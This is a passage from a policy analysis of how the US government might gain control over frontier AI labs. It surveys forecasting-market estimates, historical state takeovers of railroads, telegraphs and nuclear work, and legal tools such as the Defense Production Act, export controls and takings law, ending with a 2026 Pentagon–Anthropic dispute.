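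The labs are asking for some of this control. On 30 November 2026 Amodei suggested that the government should have the power to block training runs and releases, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal there were still no new laws. Political resistance had therefore held up legislation, though a president can do much without Congress. The labs could also get what they asked for and remain separate, since a licensing law for AI models, like the one for medicines, would still be regulation.

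### Technology firms as powers in their own right

All these objections concern what would hold the state back, on the assumption that it is the stronger party. The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned that assumption in a 2021 Foreign Affairs essay, "The Technopolar Moment". By "technopolar" he means a world in which large technology companies compete with states for power. In his summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he argues that these companies hold a form of sovereignty over digital space because they own the infrastructure and write the rules.

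Bremmer's main example is the aftermath of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off the social network Parler, all without a government order. He also notes that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, first discovered that Russian hackers had broken into US government agencies. He sorts companies by their aims into globalists, which want states to leave them alone; nationalists, which serve their home government; and techno-utopians, whose founders hope to take over the work of states.

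Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in *Foreign Policy* that anyone betting on the future should bet on states. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces the core of his argument. He argues that people turn to the government in an emergency, not to Apple's chief executive. Governments wrote the laws that give companies privileges such as limited liability. The Chinese company Huawei lost its supply of chips because a government blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force, and their citizens will fight for them.

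Bremmer had already conceded part of this. He wrote that states have the means to rein companies in, because servers, data centres, money and staff are all in some state's territory, but that it is uncertain whether states can and will use those means. Frontier labs are especially exposed because they need enormous data centres that are easy to find and hard to move. Walt is probably right about what a determined government could do to a lab.

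But a government can't coerce a company if it depends on that company too much. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), Bremmer recalls that Elon Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites after the Russian invasion. Musk then refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. By Bremmer's account, even the Pentagon could not change his mind, which means SpaceX passed the exit test.

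In the same article, Bremmer changes his forecast. He argues that AI and other frontier technologies cannot grow without state support, and that some technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state now want to capture it. His main fear for the United States is a fusion of the two that serves a small technology elite. Bremmer, the best-known defender of the idea of independent technology powers, has therefore come to expect something like a merger. It is not the kind defined here, because a state that lends its powers to a company's owner does not gain any decision rights over the company by doing so.

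### What forecasters have said

The public forecasting platforms offer little on this. Most of their questions come from Manifold, where people bet play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The largest and most carefully worded is Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*. It resolves yes only if the government has "direct managerial authority" that is dominant, though not necessarily complete. Officials holding most of OpenAI's board seats would count, as would credible reports that the government consistently directs the chief executive's major decisions, but a special contract with the government would not.

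Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* distinguishes hard nationalization, meaning majority ownership or comprehensive control, from soft nationalization, which requires at least one condition from two of three groups (management, operations and finance). Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) uses the same two labels, but its forecasters enter probabilities without betting.

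Other estimates appear in the listings beside Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. Two narrower questions are only about the government owning shares. One is Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta*, which also covers xAI. The other is a real-money bet on the site Polymarket, which Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* tracks.

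| Question | Date of estimate | Forecasters | Estimate | Problem under a decision-rights definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 (Manifold) | February 2026 | 88 | 21% | Ignores control by contract; counts a forced shutdown or one-off copying of a model |
| Any frontier lab nationalized by 2030 (Manifold) | June 2025 | 8 | Soft 78%, hard 47% | Ignores a veto over public releases; counts some mild measures |
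| Any frontier lab nationalized by 2030 (Metaculus) | Opened December 2024 | 2 | Soft 75%, hard 40% | Too few people to mean much |
| Top US lab nationalized by 2030 (Manifold) | January 2025 | Not given | 42% | "Nationalized" may leave out control without ownership |
| OpenAI nationalized, or the Defense Production Act applied to it, by mid-2030 (Manifold) | January 2025 | Not given | 32% | A single order under the Act could leave OpenAI independent |
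| US or UK nationalizes a frontier lab by 2035 (Manifold) | January 2025 | Not given | 44% | As for the top US lab |
| Congress funds a Manhattan Project-style AI programme by June 2025 (Manifold) | February 2025 | Not given | 8% | Funding alone gives no control |
| US owns at least 5% of a major AI company by 2026 (Manifold) | December 2025 | 7 | 10% | Covers ownership only |
| US takes a stake in OpenAI by the end of 2026 (Orrery) | May 2026 | Not given; about $3,000 on offer | 13% | Covers ownership only |

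The conditions of the two "any frontier lab" questions make them weaker support for a merger than they appear. Security clearances for some researchers plus a profit-sharing rule would count as soft nationalization, even if the lab could still refuse every request from the Pentagon. A government veto over every public release would not be enough on its own, because the listed conditions include government approval only for large contracts, foreign customers and government or military users.

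Metaculus's published 75% chance of soft nationalization for at least one lab is what its individual figures would give if the outcomes were independent. Those figures are 25% each for OpenAI and xAI, 22% for Anthropic, 12% for Google DeepMind and 34% for any other lab, so the chance that none occurred would be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.78 × 0.88 × 0.66, or about 25%. But the outcomes are surely linked, because one law or one crisis could affect every lab at once. If they overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be only 34%.

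The 21% for OpenAI deserves the most weight because it comes from the question with the most forecasters and the closest wording, but 88 people betting play money is still weak evidence. A better question would be whether, by 2030, a US agency will have stopped a named lab from releasing a model, or made it accept a use it had ruled out, when the lab would have lost its chips, its cloud host or its other customers if it had refused.

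## Historical precedents for state control of strategic industries

Another kind of evidence is how the US government treated earlier industries it needed for war or national prestige. It has seized whole networks, hired companies to run secret factories, banned private ownership of a material, and chartered a company to carry out national policy.

### The railroads and the wires, 1917 to 1920

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its railroads could not handle the extra traffic. The companies set up a board to coordinate their trains voluntarily, and congestion eased over the summer. But by early November, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars were stuck at East Coast ports. *When the Government Took Over the Railroads* (Martorelli, 2024) describes how the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator, then told Congress that voluntary measures would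 never be enough. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railroads, using a power Congress had put in an army spending law the year before.

Wilson put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of the railroads. According to Martorelli's article in Financial History (2024), McAdoo knew that officials could not direct two million workers. He filled the regional posts with the railroads' own managers and told them to set aside their loyalty to their companies. The managers pooled locomotives and freight cars and overrode the routes customers had chosen. Within a year, a shortage of 148,000 freight cars had become a small surplus.

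Shareholders kept their shares, and the U.S. Congress (1918) guaranteed each railroad its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything above that. The president could set fares, order new track and equipment, and veto new share issues. Anyone who knowingly interfered risked two years in prison. But Congress described the law as emergency legislation that settled nothing about future policy, and it required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. McAdoo asked for five more years so that reforms could be worked out properly, but Congress refused, and the owners got their railroads back on 1 March 1920.

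The takeover of the telephone and telegraph networks had much less to do with an emergency. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) shows that the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had been arguing for public ownership since 1913. In the summer of 1918 he told Congress that the war now required it, citing enemy spies and the danger of a strike. Wilson promised to use the power only if telegraph workers walked out. The House passed the measure by 222 votes to 4, and Wilson announced the takeover six days after signing it.

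The Post Office did not know how to run a telephone system. Burleson ordered everyone to continue in their existing jobs, and at the end of 1918 he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. AT&T, the largest telephone company, kept its dividend of $8 a share while the government bore the losses. Its president, Theodore Vail, had expected to lose the company but instead became Burleson's confidential adviser. But when the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its undersea cables with a rival's, Burleson stripped its officers and directors of control and put a member of his operating board in charge.

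Burleson raised long-distance charges by 20% and then raised local charges too. A strike spread across parts of New England. The Treasury had to pay the companies about $13 million to cover the shortfall. By June 1919 AT&T, its smaller competitors, the unions and the state regulators all wanted government control to end, and the government returned the networks at the end of July. AT&T ended the year with higher rates. It also had fewer rivals, because Burleson had approved 34 consolidations of competing telephone businesses.

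Both takeovers failed the exit test completely while they lasted, as the Commercial Cable Company found. They were still not mergers, because the state's rights were temporary. The laws needed time limits to pass. A bill for permanent government operation of the telephones had died in committee earlier in 1918, and the version that passed was tied to the war. An emergency makes a seizure much easier to justify, but opponents can then argue that the seizure should end when the emergency does.

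### DuPont at Hanford

The Manhattan Project left a more durable arrangement. Companies did much of the work, and the chemical maker DuPont took on the largest construction job of the war. Calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" tend instead to bring to mind generals commanding scientists.

The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, recruited the company. In October 1942 he told its executives that the outcome of the war might depend on their agreeing to produce plutonium. They hesitated because a nuclear reactor was far outside their experience, the work would take engineers they were already short of, and they thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely. They accepted in December on unusual terms: the government would pay all the costs, take every patent and cover any losses, and DuPont would receive a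 fee of one dollar. The company had been called a "merchant of death" after the First World War and did not want to be accused of profiteering again.

DuPont did want complete control of the work. It designed, built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and the physicists in Chicago who had developed the process had to accept a subordinate role. Groves was happy with this because it spared him from coordinating academics and industrialists.

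DuPont also kept the right to leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it withdrew the following year despite a personal plea from the secretary of war. General Electric took over the plant. When the government asked DuPont for new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina in 1950, the company again insisted on full responsibility, and on a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the project. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the fee was again a dollar. DuPont ran Savannah River until 1989.

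DuPont therefore passes the exit test easily, since it refused the government in 1946 and went on selling nylon. But the state owned the plutonium plants, the product and the patents, so no company could have taken them away. The state had absorbed plutonium production without absorbing DuPont, which had made this easier by putting the project in a separate division for secrecy and administrative convenience.

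### The atomic monopoly and its loosening

After the war, Congress made the state's ownership permanent and extended it to the whole field through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, under government control. *Nuclear Power*, a Michigan Law Review article, explains that the government was to own all such material, including any produced in the future. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the programme from the Army. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the result "a virtual Government monopoly" and notes that the law left no room for commercial use.

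The US government's monopoly on civilian nuclear energy lasted eight years. Officials had kept companies out because of the Cold War, but by 1954 they had decided it was a reason to let them in. According to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry on the 1954 law, companies could now own nuclear plants under licence, use fissionable material and hold more patents, though the Atomic Energy Commission kept legal title to the material until 1964. Congress left the weapons half of the industry merged with the state and moved the civilian half to something like ordinary regulation.

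### AT&T at Sandia

Much of the military half came to be run through government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, an arrangement that still exists. The state owns the site, the equipment and the results, and sets the mission. A company or university manages the laboratory and employs its staff under a contract that comes up for renewal.

Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. In 1949 Truman asked AT&T to run it as a service to the nation. AT&T agreed to do so without profit and managed Sandia through its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, until 1993. The Justice Department had just sued to separate the two companies when Truman made his request. Defence officials later argued that a break-up would harm military work, and the 1956 settlement left the companies together. An operator that the state relies on can evidently gain some influence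 of its own.

AT&T's telephone business carried on while it ran Sandia, and its customers had little reason to notice the arrangement. When AT&T left, another contractor took over and most of the staff stayed. A similar arrangement for AI would have a lab's engineers run a government data centre with its own copy of the weights. The lab could end the contract, but the government would keep that copy.

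### Comsat, a company with a public charter

In 1962, Congress had to decide who should control communications satellites, a new technology that private firms were ready to exploit. AT&T launched its Telstar satellite that July. Some senators wanted public ownership, others feared an AT&T monopoly in space, and the Kennedy administration wanted an American-led system before the Soviet Union had one. The Communications Satellite Act, passed that August, created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private, for-profit company with a mission set by Congress.

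Telephone and telegraph companies elected six of Comsat's 15 directors, public shareholders elected six, and the US president appointed three. The government held no controlling block of shares, but it regulated Comsat's rates, launched its satellites and supervised its dealings with foreign governments. Comsat managed the international satellite network Intelsat in its early years. As rival systems appeared, Comsat's special position became harder to defend, and Lockheed Martin bought the company in 2000 after Congress lifted the limits on who could own it.

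With only three of the 15 directors, the government could not run Comsat. The charter probably mattered more, since it kept Comsat from abandoning international satellites for a more profitable business. But the national security state had no direct command over Comsat, which is better described as a heavily regulated company than as a merger with the state.

| Case | What the state held | Who ran the work | Could the company refuse? | How long it lasted |
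|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Possession, fares, investment | Railroad managers under McAdoo | No | 26 months |
| Telephone and telegraph | Possession, rates, consolidation | Industry executives under Burleson | No | One year |
| Hanford | Plant, plutonium, patents | DuPont, then General Electric | Yes, and DuPont left | Decades, under a series of contractors |
| Fissionable material | Title to all of it | The Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors | A company could stay out, but could not own any | Civilian use from 1954, private title from 1964 |
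| Sandia | Site, mission, results | AT&T, then other contractors | Yes | Since 1949 |
| Comsat | Charter, three board seats, regulation | The company's own management | Not its chartered purpose | Until 2000 |

The two wartime seizures were total but brief, and the arrangements that lasted were narrower. In those, the state kept custody of whatever was dangerous and decided its purpose, while companies did the work. Civil servants did not replace the industry's managers on a large scale in any of these cases, mainly because the government didn't have people who could do the job.

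### How well the analogy fits AI

The government built Hanford with public money, so it had no investors to buy out. Private investors have already funded the frontier labs, which makes the railroads a closer precedent. The state in effect rented the railroads for their average past income instead of buying them. That formula would give nothing to a lab that had lost money for three years, but the 1918 law let the president agree to a different sum where a company's earnings reflected "undeveloped or abnormal conditions." A temporary seizure would therefore cost far less than the $3 trillion or so needed to buy OpenAI and Anthropic, though courts might well have to decide the amount.

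Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation works best when the technology is stable, the risks are well understood and little new investment is needed. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. Neither did Hanford, yet it produced plutonium on time. Hanford had one customer, which would pay almost anything, while the telephone system had to cover its costs from a public that resented every rate increase. The 1918 experience is also weaker evidence about government management than it seems, because the war had pushed up wages and the cost of materials and borrowing, whoever was in charge. Janson and Yoo's conclusion is a good reason to doubt that officials could run a consumer chatbot business, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could run a secret military project.

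When Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on fissionable material in 1946, there were hardly any commercial users to object. Congress relaxed the law in 1954, once nuclear power stations looked practical, so that the state kept the military side and licensed civilian uses. AI already has a mass market, so a similar monopoly would meet more opposition. The 1954 arrangement would also be hard to copy, because military and civilian uses of a general-purpose model draw on the same weights, whereas ordinary reactor fuel is too weakly enriched to make a bomb.

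The next difference is that a frontier lab depends more heavily on a small number of researchers, whom competitors would hire immediately, as jhallard argued. General Electric could take over Hanford because the reactors, the procedures and much of the workforce stayed in place. DuPont's reluctance to part with its engineers suggests that skilled people were scarce in 1942 as well, but patriotism and a shared enemy kept them at work. A government taking over a lab in peacetime could not rely on those motives to keep researchers there.

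The atomic monopoly worked because nobody could build a bomb or a reactor without a rare material that was hard to make. Model weights are easy to copy and research ideas spread quickly, so neither would work as well as a point of control. Advanced chips come closest, because very few companies can make them and large clusters are difficult to hide. But the Atomic Energy Commission inherited its material from the Army, whereas private companies around the world already own the chips and use them for much besides frontier AI. Claiming title to all of them would be close to nationalizing the computer industry. Licensing the largest clusters would be more realistic and would give officials a similar veto over who could train a frontier model.

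### What six cases can say about likelihood

The six cases were chosen because the state intervened deeply, so they don't show how often it does so. The US government also paid for much of the early development of computers, microchips and the internet, but left the companies that sold them in private hands. Six deep interventions among ten strategic technologies would imply a much higher probability than six among sixty, and there is no agreed list to count from. The six cases are also not independent, since two occurred under the same president during the same war and three were part of the nuclear weapons programme.

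These cases are better evidence about what is possible. The takeover of the wires shows that a determined official with a new legal power can take control of a national industry within days by citing an emergency that has not happened. Courts do not always allow this, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The cases also give some reason to expect that, if the labs merged with the state, their own staff would still do most of the work.

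The railroads show the limits of arguing from precedent. The *Transportation Act of 1920* returned them to their owners but left intact the president's wartime power to seize them. Financial History notes that the government did not take them over when it entered the Second World War, and seized them only for a few weeks, during a labour dispute. The railroads were at least as important to that war as to the first, so military importance alone cannot explain the takeover of 1917.

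## What United States law lets the government compel

No American law in force in 2026 gives a president as much power over AI labs as Woodrow Wilson had over the railroads. Officials would have to use narrower laws, most of which Congress wrote with factories, foreign enemies or nuclear secrets in mind. The Cairo Review predicts they would consider priority orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA), export controls, security classification and the government's leverage as a buyer.

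### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three parts that are still in force. Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorises loans, purchases and subsidies to support industry. Title VII contains definitions, general powers and the date on which most of the act expires.

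According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original Defense Production Act also allowed the government to requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953. The act therefore no longer allows a president to seize a lab, its shares or its weights.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two powers. Under a priority order, a company must accept a defence contract it can perform and fill it before its other orders. Under an allocation order, the president decides how suppliers distribute materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys either kind of order risks a $10,000 fine, which is trivial for a frontier lab, and a year in prison, which would concern its executives.

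The president must judge that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Congressional Research Service also describes a scarcity test, under which the material must be scarce and essential to defence, and the government must have no other way to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In the statute, this test applies to orders that control the general distribution of a material in that market. A single priority order for a model would probably not have to meet it, but an order that redistributed the country's AI chips would.

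Title I gives the government more power over compute than over anything else a lab needs. Officials could order a chip maker to supply a military project first, or a cloud company to reserve capacity for the Pentagon. Section 707 of the act protects companies that obey from lawsuits by the customers they have to delay, so a lab that lost its chips this way could not recover damages from its supplier. If the orders covered enough capacity, the lab would fail the exit test without receiving an order itself.

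Recent presidents have often used the DPA to offer money instead. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that President Trump invoked the act on 22 October 2026 to allow financial incentives for the oil industry. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for the 2027 financial year. Such funding could help build data centres, but a lab can turn it down.

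### The 2023 reporting rule

The DPA also lets the government demand information, and President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on this power. It required developers of the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report on their safety tests, their training runs, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

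The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 that companies should report every quarter, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later. The legal basis was open to question because Congress had granted the power in order to support defence production, and most of the models were commercial products. No court ruled on the matter. The revocation left the statute unchanged, so a later president could issue a similar order.

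Officials can learn from reports of this kind which training runs and data centres they might want to control, but the reports transfer none of the six decision rights.

### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records an extension to 30 January 2026, and Congress then moved the date to 30 September. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law extended the deadline again, to 11 December 2026. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

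The act was therefore in force at the beginning of December 2026, but was due to expire within days. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress had not yet settled what would follow the stopgap law. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone notes that they can arguably place new orders under existing rated contracts. Four sections of the act never expire, including the protection from lawsuits and the review of foreign investment.

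A bill to renew the DPA until September 2031 passed its House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and limit control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Presidents declare national emergencies themselves and often keep them going for years, so the emergency requirement would restrain them less than it seems to.

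### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends controlled technology abroad. Sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. In January 2025 the department extended its licensing rules to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

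The department can move quickly against a single company by informing it in a letter that a particular item now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court, though a company can still bring constitutional claims.

These powers would give the government a say over whether a model is released abroad, where its weights go, and which foreign researchers may work with them. They cover much less of what a lab does for American customers from American data centres. The Commerce Department has also traditionally distinguished between sending someone a copy of software and letting them use it remotely, so an order against foreign use of a chatbot would have a weaker legal basis than an order against exporting a model's weights. But because a lab cannot easily check every user's nationality,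 a strict order against use by foreigners might force it to withdraw a model from everyone.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Frontier labs have foreign shareholders, so government lawyers might argue that the act covers the labs' own assets.

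The courts might not accept that argument. Congress exempted "informational materials" from the act, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, so the Court is unlikely to read the same general wording as a power to run AI labs. The act is better suited to stopping transactions than to compelling a lab to act. A president could use it to cut off a foreign investor or customer, which would hurt a lab but would not give the government control of its decisions.

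The act permits confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only of property belonging to foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack. A president could not use the 2026 war with Iran to take ownership of an American lab under it.

Two older laws come closer to allowing seizure. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a war or the threat of war can take control of facilities for wire communication and must compensate the owners. No court has decided whether a data centre full of AI chips would count as such a facility. The military draft law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain priority orders, but only orders for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A version of a model built only for the military might fit that description, but a model that the lab also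 sells to hospitals and schools would not.

### Secrecy and classification

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret when a defence agency considers disclosure a danger to national security. The order can cover inventions made with private money, and the owner can claim compensation. But the power depends on a patent application, so a lab can avoid it by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead.

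Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, so officials cannot simply declare a private lab's research secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone with no connection to the government. Congress has not written a similar rule for AI, but it could, and the rule would give officials power over publication and custody of weights without the government buying anything.

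Secrecy rules affect a lab much more once it wants classified work. The Pentagon then has to clear its staff and buildings. If foreign investors have enough influence over the company, the Pentagon can also demand safeguards such as government-approved directors. These rules can give the state real power over key staff, although a company can often confine the rules to a subsidiary that does only classified work.

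### Procurement conditions

The government can also refuse to buy a lab's models. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in January 2026 that all Pentagon AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. A lab that accepts this clause lets the military decide which uses are permitted for the models it buys. If the contract also places a copy of the weights on government machines, the military gains custody of that copy.

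A lab can decline a government contract, and its civilian products keep their usual terms. Agencies can put more pressure on it through two supply-chain-risk statutes that let them exclude a supplier. But the First Amendment generally bars the government from using its funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme.

| Legal tool | Decision rights it could transfer | Main limit |
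|---|---|---|
| DPA priority and allocation orders | Compute; possibly permitted uses | Most of the act expires; no power to take property |
| DPA information demands | None | Officials learn facts but gain no veto |
| Export controls | Release abroad; where the weights go; some say over foreign staff | Weak hold on domestic use |
| Emergency economic powers | A veto over some foreign deals | A foreign interest must exist, and information is exempt |
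| Invention secrecy | Publication of methods | Applies only to patent applications |
| Classification | Key staff and custody, for secret work | Most private research is outside it |
| Procurement conditions | Permitted uses; custody of any copy the lab delivers | The lab can decline the sale |

None of these legal powers transfers ownership of a lab. Together they could still produce a merger, particularly if officials used the Defense Production Act to control compute and export licences to control foreign releases.

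### Youngstown and the limits on presidential power

A president might try to act without any statute. Truman did so in April 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The DPA's requisition power existed, but the government considered its procedures too slow, so Truman relied on his own constitutional powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him.

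Lawyers still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

- With authorisation from Congress, express or implied, the president has all of his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate. Courts will nearly always uphold him.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on circumstances.
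- Against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, because Congress had already provided other procedures for taking property.

A DPA priority order for a product that a lab already sells would belong in the first category. An order to hand over weights would be harder to classify if no statute authorized it. The government would argue that Congress has never forbidden such an order. The lab would reply that Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953 and has not restored it. The lab has the better argument, but letting a power expire is weaker evidence of opposition than voting it down.

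Long cooperation between the labs and the executive branch could also expand what the government can compel. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend private claims against Iran although no statute clearly authorised it, partly because Congress had tolerated similar settlements for decades. If presidents spend years reviewing models before release and Congress does not object, a future president could cite that history when a lab refuses a review.

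How quickly a court acts also matters. In *Youngstown*, a district judge blocked the steel seizure after three weeks, and the mills went back to their owners. If officials copied a lab's weights on the first day, a judge could order them to delete the copies three weeks later, but the lab would have no easy way to check whether they had.

### Bills that mention nationalization

Authorisation from Congress matters so much under Jackson's framework that even an early draft bill is relevant. The Cairo Review attributes the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" to a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and interprets it as a sign of contingency planning for superintelligence. This part of the draft appears to come from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. That bill would have the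 Energy Department test advanced models and propose ways for the government to oversee superintelligence, including nationalization.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill's instruction to study nationalization would not authorise anyone to carry it out. If the bill passed and a president then seized a lab, the president might even have a weaker case in court, because Congress would have considered nationalization and asked only for proposals. The bill's testing requirement would matter more in practice, because developers could not deploy an advanced model unless they took part in the testing programme. That would give officials some control over releases.

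### What the Fifth Amendment makes the government pay for

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure this by fair market value. The clause does not normally prevent the taking. If the taking is lawful, the owner sues for money afterwards, so the amendment mainly affects the price of a merger.

A temporary government takeover counts as a taking of property, even if the old managers stay. During the Second World War, the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike and left the owners' staff to run them. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the government had to cover losses from a wage increase it had imposed. A lab under government direction could make a similar claim for far larger sums.

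Weights probably count as property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A pesticide maker had given research data to regulators, and it could claim compensation where the government had promised to keep the data confidential. It had no claim for data it submitted later to get a licence, knowing the government might disclose them. A licensing law for AI could likewise make access to the weights a condition of releasing a model.

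Forcing a lab to hand over a copy of its weights would also cost the government much less than taking over the lab. The lab would keep its own copy and its customers, so the government could argue that it owed only a reasonable licence fee. The lab would answer that the weights are valuable mostly because they are secret, and that each additional copy gives thieves another chance to steal them.

Regulation can amount to a taking if it goes too far. Since *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts have usually weighed the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the character of the government's action. Companies seldom win. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more essential mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government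 owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines or used them itself. An order to pause a training run would be much like the order to close the mines, while an order to move the lab's own chips to a military project would be more like a seizure. Takings law therefore adds little to the cost of most soft nationalization.

### An order for a model without usage limits

Suppose the Pentagon uses Title I to order a lab to deliver its best model without usage limits. The order could mean any of three things, and the lab's legal position differs for each.

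A priority order might concern only the contract terms. The lab already sells the model to the government, and the Pentagon wants the same model without the clauses that forbid certain uses. This is the government's strongest case, because it is asking for an existing product that the lab plainly can deliver. But the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier refuse a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. The lab would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would reply that the exception protects prices and payment, and that no supplier should be able to use its contract terms to exempt itself from a defence statute.

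The order might also cover filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests before or after they reach the model. Removing them takes engineering work but no new training. If the lab has already switched them off for some trusted customers, it would struggle to claim that it does not sell a version without them. A lab also weakens its legal position each time it builds a more permissive version for one agency.

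The most difficult demand is for a model without the refusals that the lab has trained into its weights. In jhallard's thought experiment, Anthropic replies that it has no such product and that the government cannot specify one technically. The regulations favour the lab because they let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, again unless the department directs otherwise. The statute is less clear, because it covers anyone "capable" of performing the contract. In March 2020 Trump used the DPA to order General Motors, a car maker, to produce ventilators, but the company was already preparing to make them and did not contest the order. The DPA probably does not cover a product that a lab would have to create by retraining, but no court has settled the point.

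A lab could also argue that the government violates the First Amendment by compelling it to change its model's output. That argument is strongest against forced retraining and weakest against a change in contract terms.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government's authority under the law depended on what it was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for a law firm, treated the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute called the threat an overstep by the executive branch, and AP reported that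 some experts considered such a use of the law unprecedented and open to challenge.

These writers disagreed more about what the Pentagon was asking for than about the statute. The act gave the Pentagon an arguable case if it wanted new terms for an existing product, but a demand for a redesigned model would stretch the act well beyond its usual use. None of them argued that the government would clearly win. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, shared Rozenshtein's analysis and asked readers for credible opposing views. The act's breadth still helps the government's case. Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control".

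The threat also drew a warning from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim that using the DPA against American companies would destroy its support in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so any long-term renewal of the DPA may need their votes.

By that Friday, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen a supply-chain-risk designation instead, so no judge had to decide what the act covers. The switch is only weak evidence that officials doubted their legal case, because a designation, unlike a priority order, could punish Anthropic for refusing without needing its cooperation.

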